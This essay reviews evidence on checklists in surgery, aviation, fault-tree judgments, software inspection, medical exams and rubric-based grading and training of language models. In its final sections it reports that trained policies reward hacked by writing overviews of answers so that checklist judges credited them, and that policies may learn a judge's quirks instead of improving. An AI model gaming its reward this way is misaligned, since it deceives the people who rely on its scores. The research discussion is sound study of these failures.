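The best-known checklist in medicine is the World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the 19-item list in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. According to a summary of the study by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, the team stops to go through the items before anesthesia, just before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming who the patient is and which operation the team is about to perform.

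The researchers compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the list. WHO's *Checklist helps reduce surgical complications, deaths* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the list quickly, and Britain's National Health Service began a national program within weeks.

Ontario provided a much larger test. Starting in July 2010, the Canadian province required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and most introduced one around that time. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one before the hospital introduced its checklist and one starting three months after.

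| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% → 7% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of dying to a 3% increase. That range excludes the near-halving of deaths in the first study but includes smaller reductions that would still matter. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

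### Why the results differ

In 2019 the *BMJ* published a debate between researchers from both studies, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued that it was. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, and surgical deaths have been falling for years anyway. They also found it implausible that the list could prevent half of all deaths after surgery, since modern hospitals already required most of its steps and nobody had shown that any one of them reduces deaths. The Ontario researchers had raised two other possible explanations for the reported improvements. People may work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, and hospitals whose results improved by chance are more likely to publish them than hospitals whose results did not improve.

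Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the original study, replied that Ontario had shown what happens when a government orders hospitals to use a list without giving them enough support. They also objected that the researchers had measured the results too soon and had included many minor outpatient procedures, where deaths are rare. The Ontario data weaken the last two objections somewhat. Results were similar over longer and shorter periods, and among patients who stayed in the hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, again not a significant change.

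The objection about poor support is harder to dismiss. Nearly all of the Ontario hospitals ran a special program or training when they introduced the list, but the province didn't require formal team training. Haynes and Gawande point to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety program with the checklist as a key element. There was no such fall among patients who did not have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training, with no similar change at the state's other hospitals.

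Urbach and Dimick also cite the South Carolina results, but as an example of selection. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary program probably differ from those that drop out or never join, and the state as a whole showed no effect on deaths. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the list well, but they maintain that such teams still need a tool. They don't dispute that the list's effect is hard to separate from the training's. Both sides want hospitals to keep using the list, and Urbach and Dimick credit it with improving teamwork and involving nurses more.

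Another possible explanation for the difference is that Ontario's surgical teams already rarely omitted the steps on the checklist, so it couldn't help much. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the Ontario study (2014), Ontario's complication rate before the checklist was already comparable to the rates that hospitals in earlier studies reached after introducing one.

### Trials and later reviews

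A randomized trial could settle some of this, because chance would decide who used the list. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports one from Norway. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts without the list and the groups switch to it one after another in random order. The researchers can then compare groups with and without the list at the same time, which partly separates its effect from general improvement over time.

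The trial covered five surgical specialties at two hospitals. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that total complications fell significantly, as did infections, bleeding and unplanned returns to the operating room. Urbach and Dimick note no statistically detectable reduction in deaths. *Causal analysis of world health organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (2019), a follow-up by Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues on how well teams used the list, reports that patients also had shorter hospital stays.

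A serious weakness of the trial is that the researchers left out of the results the 25.6% of operations in which the team should have used the list but did not comply with it. Randomization makes groups comparable only if everyone stays in the group they started in. If teams tended to skip the list in rushed or difficult operations, removing those cases would have made the list look better than it was. The reviewers also found that the groups differed in their types of surgery and anesthesia, and that patients in the checklist group were more likely to have emergency operations, which would tend to make the list look worse.

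The same review describes a trial of 700 patients at a hospital in India, where deaths fell significantly but the overall complication rate did not change. In the Norwegian trial, complications fell significantly but deaths did not. The surgical teams in India knew which group each patient was in, and staff who had learned the list may have followed it out of habit with patients in the control group. The trials make some benefit plausible, but they don't establish which outcomes improve or by how much.

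Larger reviews haven't resolved the question either. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) covers 44,814 patients in 27 countries. Patients whose teams used the list had about half the odds of dying, but just as many complications. When the paper combined 11 studies, the odds of death were 25% lower with the list and the odds of complications 27% lower, although the studies varied widely. The paper cautions that hospitals that routinely use the list may simply provide better care. All 13 studies in a more recent review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, relied on convenience samples, meaning whichever patients were available.

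### Do teams really use the list?

Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. They typically relied on a coordinator, often a nurse, to record whether the team had completed the list. At a Dutch hospital that also made the list mandatory, researchers found that teams had completed it in full for only 39% of operations. Haynes and Gawande describe a similar gap in England, where hospitals documented very high use but often did not apply the list meaningfully.

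The Dutch results also show that comparing operations by how fully the team completed the list can mislead. Compared with patients treated before the list was introduced, those with a fully completed list had much lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.23), while those whose teams skipped it had higher odds (1.57). Skipping the list can hardly be worse for patients than having no list, so much of the pattern must come from differences between the operations. For example, a team rushing to save someone's life may not stop to fill in a form. The same problem affects *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, which links use of the list to fewer deaths but not significantly to fewer infections.

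The main recent review of how teams complete the list is *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022). It covers 300 studies and more than seven million operations, but only 38% of the studies described how teams went through the items. Most of the studies therefore don't show whether a team stopped and talked or ticked the boxes afterwards. Among the studies that did describe this, the benefits were clearer for communication and safety culture than for complications and deaths.

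Catchpole and Russ think the design of medical checklists makes this problem worse. For comparison, they cite the Airbus A319, whose 13 checklists for normal and emergency use fit on one folded sheet. They average about seven items, each no more than three words long, and a pilot can check each item immediately. The lists have no boxes to tick and require no signatures. By contrast, a US government checklist for preventing catheter infections has 18 items of up to 22 words, including "empower staff", which nobody can confirm by looking at an operating room. Catchpole and Russ warn that requiring signatures can encourage "gaming" and give a false impression of safety. They add that direct observation typically finds lower compliance than hospitals' own audits.

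### The Michigan intensive-care project

In Michigan, 103 intensive-care units took part in a project to prevent catheter-related bloodstream infections, which are common, expensive and sometimes fatal. Infections fell by up to 66% over 18 months, and newspapers credited a simple checklist. *Reality Check for Checklists* reports estimates that the reduction saved more than 1,500 lives and $75 million.

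The sociologist Charles Bosk and three colleagues disputed that explanation in *The Lancet* in 2009, answering "not much" to the question of what a simple checklist can achieve on its own. Two of the colleagues, Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, had worked on the Michigan project, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success. Bosk told Nichols that good physicians had used checklists for years, and that the interesting question was how the project had persuaded people who had long resisted them. In his view, safety comes from groups whose members trust one another, speak openly and readily question a colleague. A checklist can encourage such conversation, or it can make the work mechanical.

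Some later attempts to repeat the success failed, which is consistent with this view. Catchpole and Russ list the English project "Matching Michigan" among the failures, along with a surgical checklist program in Michigan itself. They add that even the conditions experts recommend, such as training, feedback and support from senior staff, don't reliably produce results. It is therefore unclear which parts of the original project reduced infections. Bosk and his colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the list did so alone, but nobody separated its effect from the effects of everything that came with it.

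### What carries over to grading

The evidence best supports short lists of known, serious omissions that people can check for on the spot. Some grading criteria fit that description. For example, a grader can check whether a reply about a baby's fever tells the parent when to call for urgent medical advice, and leaving this out could be fatal. Other criteria are closer to "empower staff", such as "Response contains correct information", from the general list that Gunjal and colleagues tried.

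Judges can also tick items without checking them. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o leaned heavily toward "yes" when it answered all the questions on a list together. Degani and Wiener saw pilots call out several items at once and get a string of replies back. The causes are presumably different, but in both cases it makes sense to take one item at a time. The advice that pilots state a value instead of saying "set" may also help judges. For example, a judge could be required to quote the question about the baby's age before crediting a reply for asking it. This wouldn't prevent every error, since Han and Kim saw a judge explain correctly why an answer should fail and then mark the criterion as met.

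A cockpit checklist can be short because pilots have other ways to catch what it leaves out. At one airline, the flow before landing, a series of steps pilots perform from memory, included a scan of the flight instruments for signs of failure, but the checklist that followed did not. A pilot who skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist would miss the scan. Dismukes and Berman recorded 48 cases in which pilots merged the flow and the checklist in this way, the most common checklist deviation they found. When a judge scores a model's output with a checklist, often only the verdicts on the listed items count, so nothing catches what the list leaves out. Clinical examiners who score students with a checklist face the same problem.

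The decisive difference between these checklists and those used to rate AI outputs is that a model in training changes in response to the judge's verdicts. A missed error that would be an isolated lapse in a cockpit can therefore become something the model learns to repeat. Aircraft and patients aren't trained to pass the checks, and a flap in the wrong position doesn't become harder to spot because a pilot once missed it. Flight crews also use their lists to do their own work well, and the pilots are on the plane if they get it wrong.

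Surgery comes closest to this situation when authorities count completed checklists. Ontario's hospitals knew their compliance figures would be made public, and those figures rose to 98% or more without a significant fall in deaths or complications. Nobody has shown that staff ticked boxes for checks they hadn't made, but nobody could have detected it from the published figures.

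## What do graders working from a list miss?

Pilots have other ways to catch what their checklists leave out, but a grader may have only a sense that the list is incomplete. Psychologists found in the 1970s that this sense is weak when they asked people why cars won't start.

### Causes missing from a diagram

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a complex system could fail. A fault tree sorts possible causes into branches, with more specific causes under each. The tree for a car that fails to start had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. The battery branch included lights left on and cold weather. A seventh branch was labeled "All Other Problems".

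Researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch of a tree diagram of possible causes. One group of 93 saw the whole tree, while two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but didn't mention that they had removed any.

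A student who noticed the gap would count the missing causes under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. With the first three branches removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14.0%. The table uses figures from a later account by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

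| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A grader might similarly think better of an answer because the list mentions fewer possible faults.

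The mechanics were professionals with about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", when they should have moved all of it, while students with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. The size of the difference is uncertain because both groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

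Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the same bias among managers in 1988. It shrank when the managers generated more causes of their own.

### Why a warning may not be enough

There are several possible reasons why people put too little under "other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of them:

- **Availability.** People judge a cause to be common if it comes to mind easily, and a cause that isn't on the page is less likely to come to mind.
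- **Ambiguity.** People may think of a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still there. Someone who thinks of a loose wire might count it as a battery problem.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included everything important. In that case, a low figure for "other" would be a reasonable inference from a misleading diagram.

Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. They also studied separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted those causes into categories. Credibility caused none of the underestimation. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse when the categories were unclear.

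Each explanation calls for a different remedy in grading. If people simply trusted the list too much, telling them it is incomplete might be enough, but that warning didn't help the students in the first experiment much. The result with managers suggests that it would be more promising to have graders write down what else could be wrong with an answer before they score it. That remains a guess, because none of these experiments involved grading.

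Grading also differs from the fault-tree task because the students had to recall missing causes from memory, whereas a grader can look at the whole answer. If a reply about a baby's fever recommends ibuprofen without an age limit, the grader can see that advice even though no item on the list mentions it. But if the reply doesn't say what to do if the baby has a seizure, and the list doesn't mention seizures either, nothing reminds the grader that the advice is missing. The fault-tree results apply more directly to this second case.

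Seeing a fault may not be enough either. In RubricBench, people could read both answers in full but still did far worse with poor rubrics than with good ones.

### Looking for faults in software documents

Software reviewers, much like graders, have to find what is wrong with the work in front of them. Before programmers build a system, reviewers often read its requirements document, which describes what the software must do. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading such documents in an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

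The participants were in teams of three. Each person worked alone for up to two hours, looking for faults, and then the team met to pool its findings. One document described a system for monitoring water levels and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. All of these faults were real mistakes by the people who wrote or adapted the documents, rather than ones the researchers had planted.

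Every reviewer received a description of the main types of fault, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Some received nothing else, which the researchers call ad hoc reading. Others also received a checklist of detailed questions drawn from companies' lists. A typical question on such lists is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member received a scenario, a set of procedures for finding one class of fault. For example, one person looked for inconsistent data types while another looked for missing or ambiguous functions.

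The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

| Document | Reviewers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level monitor | Students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Water level monitor | Professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control | Students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Cruise control | Professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The scenario teams found the most faults in all four rows, and the checklist teams found the fewest. The gap between checklist and ad hoc reading could easily be chance among students. It was statistically significant among professionals, but each of their averages comes from only two teams. At the least, the checklist didn't help either group find more faults than a general description of what to look for.

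A narrow assignment doesn't necessarily make reviewers overlook the rest of a document. Porter and Votta estimate that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. Yet in the student experiment, reviewers using scenarios found more of the faults that their scenarios targeted and no fewer of the others.

Teams that started with scenarios had to use them for the second document too, because the scenarios might have affected how they read with a looser method afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't rule out that those teams were simply better.

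An independent replication used the original materials but found no evidence that scenarios worked better (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, 1997). The paper reports that differences in culture and skills made the materials hard to apply in the new setting. That might explain the failure, but the benefit might also be smaller or less general than the first experiments suggested. Later work on program code in an industrial setting favored a related method, in which each reviewer reads from a different perspective. Teams using it found more distinct defects than checklist teams, at a lower cost. Overall, the evidence for scenarios is mixed, and these studies give little reason to think that a checklist of general questions helps people find faults.

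The difference between a question and a procedure is still useful to rubric writers. The item "Response contains correct information" is like the question about interfaces, because it gives the grader no method for checking. A procedure might be to look up the age limit for every medicine the reply mentions. This would catch the ibuprofen advice even if the rubric's writer had thought only of aspirin.

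### When experienced doctors score worse

Medical schools have used checklists to grade people since the 1970s, when Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates perform a clinical task at each of a series of timed stations, such as interviewing someone who plays a patient. An examiner can use a checklist to tick off what the candidate does, or give a global rating, which is what examiners call a holistic rating. Some global rating scales have a single mark and others have a few broad ones.

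In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents and 14 practicing family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The family physicians received the best global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

Suppose a checklist for interviewing a patient with low mood has 20 questions, worth one point each. A student who isn't sure what is wrong works through the standard questions and asks 16 of those on the list. An experienced doctor hears early on that the patient recently went a week with hardly any sleep and spent all their savings. The doctor suspects bipolar disorder and asks the six listed questions that bear on it, plus several follow-up questions that aren't on the list because they depend on the patient's answers. The student gets 16 points and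 the doctor gets 6.

A doctor graded with a checklist loses points for skipping questions whose answers would not have changed the diagnosis, and gains none for choosing the right questions or following up. The doctor can get credit for asking about sleep, but the checklist usually has no item for realizing what the answer means. A student can also memorize the standard questions without understanding what they are for.

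The result could also reflect carelessness. Experienced people sometimes skip a step because they expect to find nothing, like the pilots who called out a setting without looking at it. A doctor who doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts because the patient seems cheerful deserves to lose the point. The family physicians may have been efficient, careless or some of each, and the global ratings can show which only if the examiners could tell the difference.

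Twenty years later, Wood and Pugh checked whether the finding held more widely. They used results from 27 stations, taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. At only one station, global ratings rose and checklist scores did not. They conclude that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales at most stations, and that the belief that checklists are insensitive to it rests mainly on two psychiatry stations.

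This is good evidence against a general rule that checklists can't detect expertise. But it doesn't quite repeat the original comparison, because all of the candidates were still in training. The doctors who scored badly in 1999 were in practice, and shortcuts may become common only after years of seeing patients. Checklists may also work less well for psychiatric interviews than for other tasks, since so much depends on how a doctor interprets an answer. Experts can skip less in a procedure with a fixed series of necessary steps.

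### What a global rating adds

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both methods on the same simulated tasks, about half of them in surgery. The two kinds of score had an average correlation of 0.76, so candidates who did well on one usually did well on the other. The table shows how consistent each method was, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

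| Type of consistency | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed about equally well with either method, even though global ratings have a reputation for being subjective. The higher consistency between items isn't necessarily an advantage. An examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks for everything (the halo effect), and the items would then agree even if the marks were wrong. The checklist figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only four studies. Consistency between stations is more useful, because examiners want a result that doesn't depend heavily on which tasks a candidate got. Ilgen and colleagues concluded that checklists had done better than earlier work suggested, but that global ratings may capture subtler elements of expertise.

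A study that Regehr and colleagues published in 1998 suggests that experts filling in a checklist still notice relevant things its items don't record. In 1996, 53 surgery residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, with two surgeons marking at each. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%.

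The surgeons who had just filled in a checklist gave global ratings about as good as those from surgeons without one. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, a shortened list distorted people's estimates. One possible reason for the difference is that the surgeons knew the work well and were watching the operation instead of trying to remember what might go wrong. In this study, the loss of information came from scoring only the ticks.

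A final medical examination in Rwanda appears to show the same thing with higher stakes. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 students, who each went through 15 stations. At each station, examiners completed a checklist worth 20 marks and then rated the student as failed, borderline or passed, without seeing the checklist total. Across the whole examination, the two scores correlated at 0.92. But examiners gave six "failed" ratings across four stations, while the paper reports that no student fell below the checklist pass mark of 64.4% at any station.

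That last claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. At one station the average checklist score was 76.0% with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. If the scores were normally distributed, about seven of the 36 students would have fallen below the pass mark. An unusual distribution could explain the discrepancy, but so could a mistake, and the journal released the paper before editing it. Ibrahim and colleagues also take the six performances the examiners failed as a sign that global ratings discriminate better, but that follows only if those students performed badly. The study doesn't report what the examiners saw in those performances, so we can't tell whether they were right to fail them.

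The global ratings were more lenient on average, at 94.3% compared with 84.3% for the checklists, and at two stations every student passed. This makes the six failures more interesting, because they came from examiners who were otherwise lenient. A high correlation can hide such cases, since it mostly reflects whether the two methods rank candidates similarly. A handful of disagreements among 540 performances hardly affects it, even if those disagreements matter most to future patients.

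These studies suggest asking experts for an overall rating as well as a completed checklist, and looking closely at any answer where the two disagree. They don't show that overall ratings are better for grading AI answers. The examiners who gave the most useful overall ratings were experienced surgeons, and a language model or a rater without medical training may have less to add.

### What judges overlook

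Researchers can test a language-model judge by damaging an answer and having the judge grade it again. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), did this with HealthBench and with WildBench, a benchmark of more general questions. They took answers that the judges had already graded and reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones. They then measured how the score changed as they damaged more of the answer.

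The judges reliably caught reversed meanings. Scores fell as the researchers reversed more sentences, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant material lowered scores much less. Often the researchers had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

The fever reply from the earlier table shows why. It scored 21 out of 30 points, 10 of them for telling the parent when to call for urgent medical advice. If someone changes this to say that there is no need to call, the reply loses those 10 points and its score falls from 0.70 to 0.37. If someone instead adds ten sentences about the history of the thermometer, the score stays at 0.70 because the advice is still there. Most of the points in that table come from presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, so extra text doesn't take those points away.

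The second case is an omission, since the list has no item about padding. Padding is a real fault for the parent, because ten sentences about thermometers could hide the one that matters. One of HealthBench's own criteria for the fever prompt guards against this by requiring a referral that stands out. A rubric writer could also add an absence criterion, which requires an answer to leave something out, in this case irrelevant material. This would catch padding, but somebody has to think of each such fault in advance. *RubricRobustness* offers a way to find some of them before anyone relies on a rubric, by showing which kinds of damage to an answer leave its score unchanged.

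A judge may react to a reversed sentence without checking the item. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test that reversed the criteria and left the answers unchanged. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third model, Mistral-7B, rewrite each rubric to require the opposite. They checked the rewritten rubrics by hand. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

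Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. If the item "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" becomes "States that antibiotics treat viral infections", an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both versions, so the judge should not change its verdict. The figures therefore probably overstate the error rate. But an answer can hardly meet both versions without contradicting itself, so a judge that credits both has almost certainly made an error.

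The judge may have been partly rating the answer's general quality and attending too little to the item's wording. This would fit the results of both tests, since an answer full of reversed sentences looks bad whatever the item requires. Such a judge might even mark an answer down for a fault that the list omits, but the penalty would appear under an unrelated item and mislead anyone reading the verdicts about what was wrong with the answer.

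## What does training on rubric scores gain?

A list with gaps can still be useful in training if it leads the policy to better answers than a simpler reward would. The rubric score can't show whether it does. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that the score will rise in training whether the answers improve or the policy only learns the judge's quirks. Testing the answers against lists that weren't used in training gives better evidence, and testing them without any list is better still.

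### Partial credit

Training usually compares each answer with the average of its group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. This is common when the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of success on a hard question and writes eight answers. The probability that all eight fail or all eight succeed is

0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.43

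so 43% of such groups teach the policy nothing. With a list, one failed answer can still score higher than another, and training can move the policy toward the better one.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested this on a model that rewrites questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as keeping the key names in the question. With a hit-or-miss reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups. A reward based on how high the answer appeared in the search results raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

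Adding the rubric to training improved the searches slightly, while finer scores alone did not. With the original questions, a passage containing the answer appeared in the top three results 71.9% of the time. Training on the graded search reward left this figure unchanged, and adding the rubric raised it by about two points, to between 73.6% and 74.0%. This test doesn't depend on the rubric, because it only checks whether a passage contains the known answer. Two judges that had no rubric and no part in the training also rated the final answers slightly higher (0.755 against 0.743, on a scale from 0 to 1).

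### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues based the whole reward on rubrics. A model that saw a reference answer wrote the rubrics, and each item had to be one that a non-expert could check without looking anything up.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has essential items for applying the formula and for recommending about 150, and an important item for explaining why the first dose should only partly correct the acidity. A judge using this rubric doesn't need to know that 780 is too much.

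The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several rewards, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The simplest reward was the plain rating from 1 to 10, and in another the judge also saw the reference answer. A single rating guided by the whole list did best overall, ahead of the item-by-item score. It beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains, not percentage points.

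HealthBench is a less independent test than GPQA-Diamond. Its physician-written rubrics were new to the policy, but they are the same kind of list as the training rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini applied both. A habit that earned credit from GPT-4o-mini in training might therefore also earn credit on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple choice with one right answer, so scoring them doesn't require a rubric. The gain there is smaller, but it is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

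A further experiment helps separate the effect of the list from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| How the policy learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
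| Rating with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer alone or a rubric written without one gained about 8 points over the plain rating, while using a rubric based on a reference answer gained 12. So anyone who has reference answers can get much of the 12-point gain without a rubric. The model-written rubrics also did about as well as the physicians' own. They did much better than the generated rubrics in RubricBench, perhaps because a reference answer supplies points that the rubric writer would otherwise have to think of.

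The finer details of the rubrics mattered little. In another set of runs, training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, removing the pitfall items made no difference, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfall items were poor because writing good ones means anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human expertise.

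Rubrics may also make up for a weak judge. With the weakest of four judges, using a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%, and with one of the middle-sized judges it hardly changed.

### Checklists drawn from flawed answers

Most everyday requests don't come with a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. A checklist that a model draws up from the instruction alone may just repeat the instruction as questions, so they had four models of different sizes answer each instruction. A larger model then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

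In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little weight to causes that weren't in front of them. Flawed answers partly address this problem by showing the checklist's writer some real faults. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred checklists written with flawed answers 56% of the time and those drawn from the instruction alone 38% of the time. Policies trained on the checklists written with flawed answers also did better on two of three benchmarks and equally well on the third.

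For each checklist item, a judge scores the response from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores. If a requirement is exact, such as using the letter R at least three times, a model also writes a short program to test it, and the program's result counts as much as the judge's score. Neither the judge nor the program is reliable alone. When one user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one of the answers was gibberish in several languages. The program passed it, and the judge gave it 100 without a checklist but 0 with one.

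Here, the policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and training made the one with the higher checklist score more likely relative to the other. For comparison, the researchers let other graders choose the better answer. Two of these, Skywork and ArmoRM, were reward models, which learn from examples of preferred answers how to score new ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the best in each row in bold.

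| Benchmark | What it measures | Before training | Judge, no list | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Exact requirements, checked by program | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 | **72.6** |
| FollowBench | Answers that meet every stated constraint | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | **75.3** |
| InFoBench | Yes-or-no questions about the instruction | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | **84.1** |
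| Arena-Hard | Comparison of whole answers, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | **50.3** | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Comparison of whole answers, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | **41.5** | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Training on checklists was the only method that didn't make the model worse on any benchmark, which is a good argument for using them. But the paper's title claims too much. Checklists did best on the three benchmarks that test stated requirements, and two of those score answers with something very like a checklist. Skywork did better on the two that compare whole answers. On IFEval, which scores answers with programs instead of a judge, checklists gained only 0.1 points under strict scoring, but 2.3 points under scoring that ignores minor formatting differences.

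On safety tests, the checklists were also worse than both reward models at predicting which of two answers people had labeled as better (71% accuracy, against 93% for Skywork). Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not meant to replace safety training.

*RubricArmor* (2026), a later study, suggests that more than one model can improve on comparisons judged without a list. Three models trained on model-written rubrics all beat their original versions on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

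### Overviews instead of answers

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. If someone asks for a wedding toast, for example, the policy might reply that the toast opens with a funny story about the couple, thanks their parents and ends with good wishes. A judge checking for those three elements might credit them all, even though the policy hasn't written the toast.

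The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The item checks whether the answer directly addresses the request without excessive or off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context. They were following an earlier project that had added three fixed instructions to its reward model after a similar problem. The fix depended on someone noticing the overviews. The checklists were already based on a search for possible failures, but that search used answers from models that had not yet trained on a checklist and so had not been rewarded for writing overviews.

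### A list aimed at a known error

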